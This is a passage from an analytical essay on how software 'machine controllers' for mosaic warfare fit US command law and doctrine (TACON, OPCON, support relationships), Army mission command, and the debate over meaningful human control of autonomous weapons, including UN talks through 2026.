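A mosaic force could often need both kinds of move. Clark and colleagues suggest that a force package might include cyber units far from the fighting. The United States has separate combatant commands for cyber operations and for space, so a package of a drone, a satellite and a cyber team could involve three combatant commanders. The Secretary can order them to support one another without transferring any units, but that order may not exist when software assembles the package. Air Force battle managers met this problem in the MASH experiment, where they could plan space and cyber operations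 but not order them.

### The drone changes hands

Suppose the machine controller fills the highest priority first and places the Air Force drone under the Navy officer escorting the convoy from a frigate. Although everyone involved belongs to the same combatant command, the Navy officer may start with no authority over the drone, because aircraft normally stay under the theatre air commander, who supports the task force.

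TACON would let the Navy officer position the drone around the merchant ships, which is enough for the escort. Sending the drone to attack a radar on the coast would require OPCON, because that is a new task. Whether TACON is enough to recall the drone from the strait depends on the drone's orders. If they cover both the search and the escort, the recall moves the drone between tasks it already has, and TACON is enough. If they cover only the search, the escort is a new task and requires OPCON.

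The air commander could delegate TACON if he or she held OPCON over the drone and was allowed to pass TACON on. Otherwise the combatant commander would have to grant it. Joint Staff J7 advises task forces to settle beforehand whether they may delegate TACON further, and who decides on a unit's position, priorities, missions and protection. A screen that showed only "drone: TACON to frigate" would omit these details.

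An hour later, the controller reassigns the drone to an officer on a patrol ship. Joint doctrine does not allow two commanders to exercise the same command relationship over the same force at once, so the frigate officer's authority has to end before the patrol ship officer's begins. If jamming prevents the frigate officer from learning of the change, both officers may send the drone orders, each with good reason to think their own orders are valid.

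Losing contact with headquarters causes the opposite problem. Radio silence does not by itself change a command relationship, so the officer on the frigate would keep TACON even if the drone could no longer receive the frigate's signals. The officer on the patrol ship might then be the only person able to reach the drone, but would have no right to direct it. Context-centric C3 shifts authority as communications change, while American law and doctrine require an order to shift it. To reconcile them, somebody has to order in advance what happens when the link fails.

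### Authority granted in advance over a pool

The combatant commander could issue that order before the operation. It would list the units in a shared pool, the officers who may take TACON over them, and the conditions under which TACON passes from one officer to another. Software would check whether the conditions are met and announce each change within seconds.

The combatant commander would have to approve a rule for reassigning forces rather than each arrangement it produces. If each of 12 units could be under any of five officers or its home commander, there are 6^12, or about 2.2 billion, possible arrangements.

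The sections of the United States Code on assigning forces and on combatant commanders' powers do not mention software. A rule for transferring units seems to fit the statutory phrase "as he considers necessary" if the commander understands the rule and can revoke it, because the commander has decided beforehand when transfers are necessary. The rule fits less well if it produces arrangements that the commander could not have foreseen, or gives units to an officer whom nobody approved.

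The law is stricter about who may hold a command directly below the combatant commander. An officer can normally take such a post only if the combatant commander concurs and the assignment follows the Secretary's procedures. The Hudson Institute's idea of giving command to the qualified person with the most radio links could not meet this requirement by itself. It would probably cause fewer problems several levels down, among officers already on an approved list.

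Under doctrine, commanders stay responsible when they delegate, so it is fairly clear that the combatant commander would answer for the pool's transfer rule, and the officer on the frigate for directing the drone while holding TACON. But that officer has to know the drone has arrived. It would be hard to blame someone for neglecting a drone that the software had added to the cell while the crew was fighting a fire. Asking the officer to accept each unit would take a few seconds and avoid some disputes over blame.

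Each grant of tactical control (TACON) could expire unless the system renewed it, which would prevent two officers from directing the same unit. If a grant lasts 60 minutes and the frigate loses contact 10 minutes after the last renewal, the patrol ship cannot safely take over for another 50 minutes. Ten-minute grants would cut the wait to 10 minutes at most, but they would need six times as many renewals over radios the enemy is trying to jam, so authority would lapse more often. Someone would have to decide whether shorter gaps are worth having more of them.

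### Support without a transfer

A support relationship would leave the drone under the air commander. A common superior would name the Navy officer as the supported commander, and the air commander would provide surveillance for the convoy. Joint Staff J7 encourages this approach, which it describes as having access to other people's forces instead of owning them.

The controller could still match the drone to the convoy, but it would send the result to the air commander as a request. Software can do this without changing who commands any forces, and DARPA's ACK marketplace works in a similar way. A superior still has to establish the support relationship first, because support is also a command authority in doctrine.

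A support relationship makes it easy to identify the responsible officer, because the air commander is responsible for the drone before, during and after the escort. It does less to prevent conflicts over priorities. For example, the air commander may want the drone for a strike just as the unknown vessel turns towards the convoy. Joint Staff J7 reports seeing confusion where support relationships and priorities were unclear, and wants superiors to state how subordinates should divide their effort between their own tasks and supporting others. An order to "support the convoy" would be too vague for software unless it also specified what the air commander should give up.

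Speed depends on whether the air commander can answer. If jamming cuts off the air headquarters, the frigate may be able to communicate with the drone but have no authority to direct it. The air commander could arrange beforehand for the drone to follow the frigate's requests whenever the drone lost its link to the air headquarters. This would work almost like TACON, but within limits set by the air commander.

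A superior could also give one officer "coordinating authority", which lets that officer require others to consult but not to agree. That might help the frigate and the patrol ship share the drone on a quiet day. It would be of little use during an attack, when their commanders might disagree or be unable to talk.

### New rules for rapid transfer

The case for new transfer rules is strongest for units that move between combatant commands. The Secretary could prescribe a procedure in which software proposes a transfer and a duty officer acting for the Secretary approves or rejects it. The law requires the Secretary's authority for a transfer and the President's approval of the procedure, so a new statute seems unnecessary. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress generally leaves decisions about combatant commands' missions and force structure to the Defense Department, though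 it has intervened in particular cases.

If a duty officer had to approve every transfer, an identifiable person would be responsible for each one, but that officer could easily become a bottleneck. If the software proposed 40 transfers an hour and each took two minutes to check, the officer would have 80 minutes of work every hour. A second officer would help, provided the two did not assign the same unit to different commanders.

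The commander losing the unit may also object. The United States Code requires combatant commanders to tell the Secretary of Defense promptly if they think they have too little authority over their assigned forces to command effectively. A commander whose drones were repeatedly reassigned at short notice would have grounds to do so. Giving that commander time to object would reduce conflict but slow the transfer, so the procedure suits a few scarce units better than a large swarm.

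For the convoy, support seems the best normal arrangement, with TACON passing to a named officer if the drone loses contact with the air commander. This keeps responsibility stable most of the time and ensures that someone still has authority over the drone when the network breaks. The controller would have less freedom than Clark and colleagues want, because the air commander could refuse to lend the drone while the link was working.

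### What would change in a joint task force?

Clark and colleagues propose replacing a hierarchy of separate air, land and sea commanders with interdependent commanders. They somewhat overstate how closely today's task forces follow that hierarchy. Joint Staff J7 had already found in 2017 that commanders were not simply defaulting to it. Many organised their forces by area or function, and the international headquarters in Iraq and Afghanistan had included components for training and special operations.

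The newer part of the proposal is how often the organisation would change. Joint Staff J7 accepts that some changes to command arrangements are necessary, but advises commanders to work the arrangements out early and change them as little as they can, because changes disrupt what people have learned and distract them from the enemy. Clark and colleagues see frequent recombination as an advantage. Software could reduce the planning work for each change, but crews would still need to know whose orders to obey.

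Putting aircraft in mixed cells could also make them less flexible. Joint Staff J7 favours one air commander for a whole theatre partly because that person can shift aircraft quickly between missions. A drone that belongs to a naval cell may be easier to use around the convoy but harder to send 500 miles away.

The 2020 wargames did little to test this tradeoff. People, not the stand-in controller, assigned the large traditional ships and aircraft to the planning cells, and the games provide little evidence about transferring a unit from one officer to another during an operation. The study does not include COCOM, OPCON or TACON in its list of acronyms, and it recommends exploring the changes to doctrine in more detail.

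Congress has since sought faster links between the services. A December 2022 law required the Secretary to establish a joint force headquarters in the Indo-Pacific by October 2024. The plan for the headquarters had to cover chains of sensors and weapons from different services, including in conflicts that begin with little warning, and the use of a DARPA project called Assault Breaker II. The plan and later annual reports still had to describe the operational chain of command, and the provision did not create a new way to transfer forces.

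### When the boat belongs to an ally

Governments that contribute to a coalition keep "full command", or complete military authority, over their own forces. They lend the coalition's commander a narrower authority, such as operational control (OPCON) or tactical control (TACON), and often attach limits. Joint Staff J7 notes that partners often post a senior national representative to a combatant command, task force or subordinate headquarters to look after these national responsibilities. An American order that created a pool of units could not remove the representative's right to refuse.

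NATO's definition of operational control is also narrower than the American one and does not by itself allow a commander to split up a unit and use the parts separately. An allied frigate that arrives with three unmanned boats might therefore have to keep them, even if the controller could put each to better use.

The controller would also have to treat a national limit as a prohibition, not as a weak bid. Suppose an allied government lets its boat escort merchant ships but not enter the strait. Even if that boat had a 0.9 chance of completing a search in the strait and the best American unit had only a 0.2 chance, the controller would have to send the American unit or ask the ally's representative to change the limit.

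## Can mission command work with machine control?

An officer with clear authority over a drone may still have to decide whether to use it as ordered. Mission command lets subordinates choose how to carry out a task, and sometimes it requires them to abandon the task. Machine control can fit this approach if the officer on the spot can change the software's task, but it fits badly if the officer can only carry out tasks that someone else has entered.

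### From Jena to the current manual

The U.S. Army traces mission command to the reforms that followed Prussia's defeat at Jena in 1806, which its 2019 manual misdates to 1809. Reformers such as Scharnhorst and Gneisenau wanted a way to command large armies spread over wide areas. They realised that field commanders often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond better if they could decide for themselves. The manual names Moltke alongside them, though he was a small child in 1806 and became chief of the general staff only in 1857.

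The German army wrote the approach, Auftragstaktik ("mission tactics"), into its regulations in 1888, after decades of debate and three wars. A commander gave a subordinate a clear goal, the resources to reach it and a time limit. The subordinate made the plan and had to act on the situation as he saw it, even against earlier instructions. Moltke thought that commanders who kept intervening gained very little, took over other people's work, made those people less effective, and ended up with more tasks than they could manage.

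The Army now lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A force has to build the first three before it fights, mostly by training together. The commander then writes an intent, which gives the purpose of the operation and the result wanted. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. A mission order covers who, what, when, where and, above all, why. In the Second World War, Field Marshal Slim let his staff write his orders but always drafted the intention himself.

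Subordinates can also show a superior that they understand the purpose of an order. In April 1864 General Grant told General Sherman to break up Johnston's Confederate army, left the method to him and asked to see his plan. Sherman sent the plan and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. Grant could therefore check Sherman's understanding of the purpose as well as his plan.

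### When to depart from an order

Disciplined initiative means following an order until it no longer suits the situation, then acting to achieve the commander's intent. An order may stop being suitable because the enemy does something unexpected or a much better opportunity appears. The U.S. Army tells subordinates to consider whether the new action would further the commander's intent, and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting the rest of the operation.

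Before departing from an order, the subordinate should contact the commander if there is time. If there is no time or contact is impossible, the subordinate must depart from the order and report afterwards. A subordinate who is unsure whether to ask or act should act, provided the action stays within the commander's intent. The Army treats this as a duty, so a lieutenant who carries out a pointless task to the letter has not followed doctrine.

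### How software could help

Clark and colleagues think mission command, as the American military now practises it, has a serious weakness. Junior leaders who lose contact with headquarters have no planning staff, so they may make poor decisions or fall back on familiar tactics that an enemy can predict. A machine controller aboard a lieutenant's own ship could do the planning and keep working without that link.

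The Army's history gives some reason to doubt that leaders without staffs become predictable. In July 1943, high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions were nearby, cut communications and set up roadblocks. The most alarmed Germans reported ten times the real number of paratroopers. Mosaic warfare is meant to cause this sort of confusion, and the paratroopers caused it without planning software. But the Army chose a success to illustrate its doctrine, and took the account from a popular military website. The paratroopers also had less to coordinate than a lieutenant with drones and boats in several places, and software seems most likely to help with that kind of coordination.

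In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, Hinote (2024), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, proposes that commanders train "command algorithms" through thousands of simulations and send them to subordinate headquarters when fighting begins. A headquarters that loses contact would then have a detailed model of what its commander wanted, in addition to a written statement of intent.

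In his example, set during a defence of Taiwan, the main headquarters is cut off and each of two subordinate headquarters believes it has taken over. A missile unit receives conflicting requests from them, and its algorithm rejects both. The rejections alert the two headquarters to the mistake, and they return to their primary and secondary roles.

This example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it, and Hinote calls his division of work between people and machines a set of hypotheses. An algorithm trained in simulations would probably reflect the commander's wishes best in situations the commander had imagined, but initiative matters most in situations the commander had not imagined. Hinote expects such surprises and wants subordinates to work "inside the loop", noticing when an algorithm departs from the commander's intent and correcting it while it runs. For instance, they might notice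 that it was using up scarce missiles too quickly.

Hinote acknowledges that officers would need to understand the intent more deeply than they do now. They might also get less practice applying it if an algorithm made most of the routine decisions. Hinote proposes that commanders, staffs and algorithms train together repeatedly, which seems sensible but would take a lot of busy officers' time.

There is some evidence that AI makes these decisions faster. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, by the communication professor Sorin Matei and the Army intelligence specialist Kyle Reed, cites a simulation run by students at the US Military Academy in which AI decision aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it by 30 per cent, from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. We can learn little about mission command from this result, because a force can fire faster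 whether or not its junior leaders have any freedom. The 2020 wargames are slightly more relevant, because the traditional team narrowed the gap with the mosaic team for a while by assuming that its subordinates would use more initiative.

### How software could get in the way

A task order might leave out the purpose of the task. In the 2020 wargames, orders had a place for the task's "context", which could include its purpose, but Clark and colleagues don't require commanders to include it. They describe "mission-command style task orders" that let units act with autonomy, so they evidently expected mission command and machine control to work together. But a course of action is a weaker check than Sherman's letter. It shows the commander which units would go where, but the plan might look right even if the software had not accounted for the task's purpose.

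The controller might also take away units that a subordinate was counting on. Suppose a lieutenant's plan needs three units for four hours, and each unit has a 10 per cent chance of being sent elsewhere in any hour. If these chances are independent, the probability of keeping all three units to the end is 0.9^12, or about 28 per cent, and few people would attempt an ambitious plan at those odds.

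Human superiors take units away too, and another commander may need them more. But a person usually has to spend time arranging a transfer, and the officer who loses the unit can object. Software could make transfers so easy that they happen for small gains, unless its designers program it to account for the disruption.

Frequent transfers could weaken trust as well. The U.S. Army thinks that trust grows mainly through shared experience, and units that have just joined a cell may not have any together. The Army's partial answer is that common doctrine and training let hastily assembled units work together. This should help two crews who learned the same methods more than it helps a lieutenant who has to guess how an unfamiliar drone will behave.

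The third danger is that a detailed live picture will tempt superiors to interfere. When the Army released its 2019 manual, Stenson and Crisco quoted Major General Douglas Crissman as saying that the goal was "always to empower subordinate decision making". Soon afterwards, two retired colonels argued in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, that new doctrine might not be enough. They had analysed 52 student research projects on mission command and talked to commanders and senior sergeants. They blamed low trust and fear of risk, especially in garrison, where even leisure travel could require a risk-planning worksheet. When something goes wrong, they wrote, the Army tends to add a checklist and require more people to approve the next decision.

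The colonels thought leaders found it easier to delegate in the field because it is hard to micromanage units spread over many kilometres. If they were right, distance has protected subordinates from micromanagement, and a live picture of the battlefield would remove some of that protection. The evidence is largely officers' opinions, and the colonels were not studying AI. Still, the example of American commanders who circled above firefights in Vietnam suggests that the concern is reasonable.

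Matei and Reed recognise this danger, as well as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. They propose using AI to sort information so that detailed information goes up the chain of command and short, relevant guidance comes down. They argue that more information improves decisions only up to a point, and then makes them worse. They also cite Anthony King's study of divisional headquarters to support the need for systems that can sort large amounts of data. That is a good reason to want better sorting, but it doesn't show how AI would affect subordinates' freedom.

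The proposal would give senior headquarters the fullest picture, so commanders there might be just as tempted to intervene. Junior leaders still couldn't weigh reports that the filter left out. Software can reduce these risks only if people also decide which reports must get through and when a superior may step in.

Matei and Reed would also measure trust partly by how often commanders adopt the AI's recommendations, so a lieutenant who rightly rejected one would lower the score.

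### A search that no longer matters

Suppose a lieutenant on the patrol ship leads a cell that includes the drone. The task order is to search the strait until dusk. That morning, the commander on the frigate explained that the convoy might pass through the strait in the evening and needed to know whether the strait was safe. In the afternoon, jamming cuts the link to the frigate. The lieutenant then sees the merchant ships turn onto a longer route south of an island, where nobody is keeping watch.

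Under Army doctrine, the lieutenant should try to reach the commander and, if that fails, consider moving the drone. Watching the southern route would clearly serve the commander's intent if the convoy has changed course for good. But the ships might only be avoiding something and may return to the strait.

Let *p* be the chance that the change is permanent. Suppose moving the drone gains 1 if it is, and costs 3 if the ships come back to an unsearched strait. The lieutenant should move the drone when

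*p* > 3(1 − *p*),

which means *p* has to be greater than 0.75. If the lieutenant puts it at 0.9, the drone should go south. If it is only 0.6, the search should continue, even though the order has probably lost its purpose.

The controller in the 2020 study doesn't make this judgement, because it plans from the orders people give it:

| | Human subordinate under Army doctrine | Machine controller and units in the 2020 study |
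|---|---|---|
| Choosing how to do a task | Decides within the commander's intent | Propose tactics for a person to approve |
| Finding that the task has lost its purpose | Must act if there is no time or way to ask | Continue until a person changes the task order |
| Reporting | Explains the new situation as soon as possible | Report success, failure or events the commander listed |

This doesn't necessarily prevent the lieutenant from acting. Clark and colleagues give each cell its own commander, so the lieutenant could presumably enter a new task and let the controller plan it, much as mission command intends. But they don't settle whether a cell commander may cancel a task set by a superior. If the lieutenant could only add the southern route as a lower priority, the controller might keep the drone in the strait.

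While the link is down, the other cells' controllers would predict what the drone was doing, and would probably assume that it was still searching. The frigate might bring the convoy back because of that prediction. A human commander could make the same mistake, which is why doctrine requires commanders to consider the effect on the rest of the operation before they depart from orders.

If the lieutenant also lost contact with the drone, it would keep searching the strait. Nothing has prevented the search, and the commander probably didn't list a change in the convoy's route as something to report. A crew that knew the purpose of the search would have to consider leaving. Programming the drone to do the same would let it choose its own task, which goes beyond what the study proposes.

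### What would preserve initiative

The easiest improvement is to write the purpose into every task order. "Search the strait so that the convoy can pass through it this evening" is only a few words longer than "search the strait until dusk", and the lieutenant can use the stated purpose even if the controller can't. Software that interprets text might also flag tasks that events have made pointless, though the military would have to test how often it was wrong.

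Cell leaders also need an override that lets them redirect a unit directly, which the wargames didn't allow. Steering commanders away from familiar tactics is reasonable when there is time to plan, but it doesn't justify leaving a drone in the wrong place. Before the lieutenant confirmed the move, the controller could show which other tasks depended on the search. It could send the change to the other cells once the link returned.

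Hinote warns against giving people only an on/off switch for the algorithms, since a unit that suddenly did everything by hand would slow down badly. An override for a single unit avoids this, because the software could keep planning for the other units.

Leaders will also have to believe they can override the software without ruining their careers. If a lieutenant rejects a recommendation and a convoy suffers for it, the rejected recommendation may be on record. Under the Army's 1941 field regulations, inaction deserved more severe censure than an error of judgement. Superiors would have to apply the same standard to someone who overruled a computer in good faith.

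Finally, cell leaders should be able to reserve some units for a fixed time. If the lieutenant in the earlier example could reserve two of the three units, the chance of keeping all three for four hours would rise from 28 per cent to 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent. Another commander might have a better use for a reserved unit, so a superior should be able to end the reservation, preferably after hearing what the lieutenant planned to do with the unit.

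A wargame could test these features fairly easily. Organisers would jam the link after the orders went out and then change the convoy's route, permanently in some games and briefly in others. Some teams would have both the purpose and an override, some only one, and the rest neither. The organisers could then count how often leaders abandoned a useless search and how often they abandoned one the convoy still needed.

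## Is "meaningful human control" the control that soldiers mean?

The drone in the convoy example only moves and watches. Campaigners and lawyers started a separate debate about control, which applies once a drone or boat is allowed to open fire. They proposed "meaningful human control" as the standard for how far people must govern the use of force. It includes judging an attack and answering for it, which most military theory puts under command.

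### Where the phrase came from

*Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British weapons-law campaign group Article 36, asked the British government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. Ministers had already promised that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence note said it would be only a small technical step from an aircraft that finds a target and requests permission to fire to one that fires based on its own sensor data. The ministry thought this would be legal if the system applied the law of war properly. Article 36 objected that the law requires moral judgement. Somebody has to decide how much harm to civilians is too much for a given military gain, because no formula states it.

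The word "meaningful" was there to exclude token involvement. Article 36 (2015) later explained that control had to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer says so. The 2013 paper set three minimum requirements:

- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon.
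- Action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

One attack can include several targets. But Article 36 thought that control would stop being meaningful if a weapon made further attacks that each needed a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

Other people soon dropped the words "individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that the shorter phrase could mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. These are very different demands. A navy might meet the first by testing a weapon thoroughly, training its crews and fitting an off switch, without anyone judging a particular attack.

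The versions also differ in strictness. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, wanted operators to be fully aware of the target area, have time to deliberate and be able to call off an attack quickly. That would rule out some weapons that militaries have used for decades, such as long-range missiles that operators cannot call back after launch. The Ethical Autonomy project (2015), at an American think tank, proposed a looser version that required informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, a properly tested weapon and trained operators.

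### Reasons and responsibility

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a system of people and machines.

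Under the "tracking" condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The surrender of an enemy boat's crew is a strong reason not to fire, so a system that would fire anyway fails the condition.

The "tracing" condition requires that what the system does be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, and must appreciate that others may rightly hold them responsible. The person need not be acting at the moment of harm. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to steer but is responsible for the crash because they decided earlier to drink and drive.

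Constant human supervision is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet these conditions. Both could go unmet if an operator approved every strike without understanding it. A weapon that attacks without approval for each strike might meet both if it responded reliably to the right reasons and a suitable person answered for it. Article 36 would still object that nobody had started that particular attack.

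The tracking condition is hard to test because people's reasons conflict. A commander may want to save time while the law requires another look at the target, and someone has to decide which reason is relevant. The condition also applies to systems that attack nobody. The drone that kept searching the strait after the convoy had permanently changed its route would fail it.

### Three meanings of "control"

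| | What someone or something controls | What good control requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | A measurable quantity, such as temperature | Feedback that reduces the error | The heating stays on in a hot room |
| Military coordination | The activities of a force | Orders, reports and procedures that keep units working towards the aim | The drone and the boat both leave the convoy |
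| Arms control | The use of force | A person who understands an attack, decides on it and answers for it | A weapon strikes a boat that nobody has assessed |

A guided missile that lands almost exactly on its aim point is under excellent control in the engineer's sense, even if it was aimed at the wrong building and nobody considered who was inside. An unguided shell can't be corrected after firing, but an officer may have considered its target carefully beforehand.

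In its 2019 lists, the U.S. Army puts information under control, but decision making and responsibility under command. Starting an attack is a decision, and accountability is close to responsibility, so two of Article 36's three requirements are mostly about command.

A soldier might therefore find "human command over attacks" a more natural name for the standard. But Article 36 also wants some person to have judged each attack, whoever holds command. Military command does not require this, since commanders routinely delegate the decision to fire and remain in command without knowing about each shot.

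### Two ways to misunderstand the proposal

A machine controller controls forces in the military sense when it matches units to tasks, for example by sending an unarmed drone to escort the merchant ships and a boat to search the strait. People who know the weapons debate may hear "machine control" as a plan to let software decide whom to attack. In this example, the software has not used force or chosen a target. The assignment therefore does not breach meaningful human control, because there is no attack over which a person could have lost control.

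The opposite mistake is to assume that "human command" means a person judges every attack. Suppose the commander orders armed drones to destroy hostile fast boats in the strait until dusk, states the acceptable risk and approves the controller's plan. Three hours later, a drone detects a boat of the right size and speed and fires on it. The boat belongs to a fishing crew hurrying home. A person set the aim, area, time limit and acceptable risk, and remains responsible for the operation, but nobody judged whether this boat was a lawful target.

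In a British parliamentary debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister offered similar reassurance, saying that a person always sets the parameters when defensive weapons operate automatically. Article 36 had already replied that nobody expected autonomous weapons to operate without such parameters, and that setting them was "clearly not sufficient human control". Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where.

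Limits can still make a large difference. Suppose a civilian boat crosses the strait every two hours on average. The drones would meet an average of three boats if they had permission to fire for six hours, but only 0.08 if they had it for ten minutes. With the shorter period, the commander could also look at the strait just before giving permission. Article 36 acknowledges that people justify automatic anti-missile guns on ships in roughly this way, arguing that the operator understands the sensors and controls where and for how long the guns are active.

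The Red Cross (ICRC) *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as warships, tanks and military radars. Civilian objects can become lawful targets when people use them for military purposes, and stop being lawful targets when that use ends. A bus may carry troops in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, and a fast boat in the strait could change roles just as quickly.

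### Who has control when many people take part?

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal researcher, thought the debate focused too much on one operator and one weapon at the moment of attack. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued that militaries already spread control across a long targeting process. Commanders set objectives, analysts study possible targets, and specialists compare weapons and estimate their effects. A commander then decides and assigns forces, crews plan and carry out the mission, and others assess the result.

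A pilot above the clouds may release a satellite-guided bomb on coordinates that someone else supplied, knowing little about the building below and perhaps never seeing it. On Ekelhof's account, assessing human control means looking at what everyone did from the first objective to the final assessment. Looking only at the cockpit would make that control seem weak.

This description seems right, and it means that having a person press the last button is a poor test of human control. However, each person involved may have too little control, and their shares do not automatically add up to enough. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called a similar difficulty in government "the problem of many hands". Suppose an analyst identifies a harbour warehouse as a missile store on Monday, and a lawyer and a commander approve an attack on Tuesday. Families take shelter in the warehouse on Wednesday,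 and an operator launches the missile on Thursday. The analyst knew the building best but had moved on to other work, while the operator could have stopped the attack but knew of no reason to. Everyone did their assigned job, but nobody judged the attack on the facts as of Thursday.

Ekelhof's account and Article 36's standard are closer than they first appear, since Article 36 also expects planners to have adequate information. Distributed control could meet the standard if someone with up-to-date information brought the separate contributions together and had the authority to stop the attack. Listing everyone who had contributed would not be enough.

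Her account also makes it harder to defend machine control as mere allocation. Comparing weapons and assigning forces are two of the steps in targeting, and the machine controller would take over much of both. This hardly matters in the escort example, because nobody is attacking anything. But if the task is to strike the warehouse, the choice between a small missile on a drone and a large one on a frigate affects who nearby might die, so a person who approves the target without seeing that choice has judged only part of the attack.

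### The wording at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any state can block a proposal, and they have never agreed to make "meaningful human control" the official term. The group Article 36 did not insist on the word "meaningful". The Australian Army Research Centre cites a paper in which the group treated "appropriate", "significant" and "necessary" as similar. Britain uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*.

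The United States has long preferred the term "judgment" to "control". A Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 working paper for the talks, the American delegation argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgement, by reflexively approving whatever strikes it recommended. Article 36 makes nearly the same complaint about pressing a button. Judgement is also the part of the standard that soldiers would recognise as command. But the American wording does not specify how much judgement is appropriate, or whether a person must exercise it for each attack or can do so hours earlier.

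A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its 2025 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes delegates still debating what this meant. The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, records the American delegate praising the report's paragraphs on "control and human judgment" and saying they explained why both were necessary for complying with the law of war. In that order, "human" describes the judgment but not necessarily the control. Italy's delegate nevertheless took both to be human, and added that people could exercise them directly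 or indirectly.

Some governments do not think the phrase "meaningful human control" adds any obligation. In an earlier United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing law and did not require constant direct control. Russia accepted human control but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. A draft discussed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) also used military language, and Armenia's delegate welcomed its mention of "a responsible human chain of command and control". That wording requires responsible people to be in charge of the weapon but leaves open whether they judge each attack.

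Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the final report's requirement for human control and judgement, but said that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The Red Cross had considered such requirements essential to making control meaningful. They would also help with the tracing condition, because it is hard to answer for a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict or explain.

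The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the United States had proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines. On 21 November the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". As of December 2026, governments have agreed to keep working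 on the subject but have not agreed on a binding rule about human control.

The experts' definition of an autonomous weapon may matter more to the 2020 proposal than their wording on control. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's December draft, described a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system could still meet the definition if a person set the target's parameters. In September 2026 the chair added that whether a system qualifies depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. He distinguished between a particular formation that people have identified themselves and a class of targets, such as "hostile fast boats", from which the system chooses. The definition still covers systems that choose within a class.

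A machine controller that only proposes courses of action would probably fall outside this definition. But if a controller picked targets from sensor reports and sent firing orders to drones that could only follow them, no single drone would be an autonomous weapon, though the controller and drones together might be.

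## When does machine control become command?

A machine controller, like an autonomous weapon, is best judged by what it can do, because a system called "machine control" may also command. In the 2020 study, the machine controller proposes force packages and tactics and groups units under commanders, and it might later issue orders too. Mosaic forces would also recombine during a mission, and a controller that went beyond the study's proposal could set its own tasks.

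At least four tests can be used to tell whether a function is command. The first is Pigeau and McCann's table, which classifies creating or changing a structure as commanding and running it as controlling. The others are the U.S. Army's elements of command, legal authority over forces, and decision rights, judged by whose choice others follow in practice.

| Function | Pigeau and McCann's table | Army elements | Legal authority | Decision rights in practice |
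|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing force packages | Commanding if the package is new, otherwise controlling | Control, as information for a decision | None needed to propose | The commander's, if the options really differ |
| Choosing tactics | Commanding if the tactic is new, otherwise controlling | Command, unless a person makes the choice | Needed to direct movements, not to suggest them | Largely the controller's, if nobody can edit the plan |
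| Grouping units under commanders | Commanding | Partly command, partly control | A commander's order, or a rule a commander approved | The controller's, and it also moves other people's rights |
| Issuing orders | Controlling, if the order is unchanged | Control, using the commander's authority | The commander's | The commander's |
| Recombining forces during a mission | Controlling if the plan covers the change, otherwise commanding | Partly command, partly control | TACON within existing tasks, OPCON for new ones | The controller's, if nobody approves the change |
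| Setting its own tasks | Commanding | Command | OPCON, which software cannot hold | The controller's |

### Why the tests disagree

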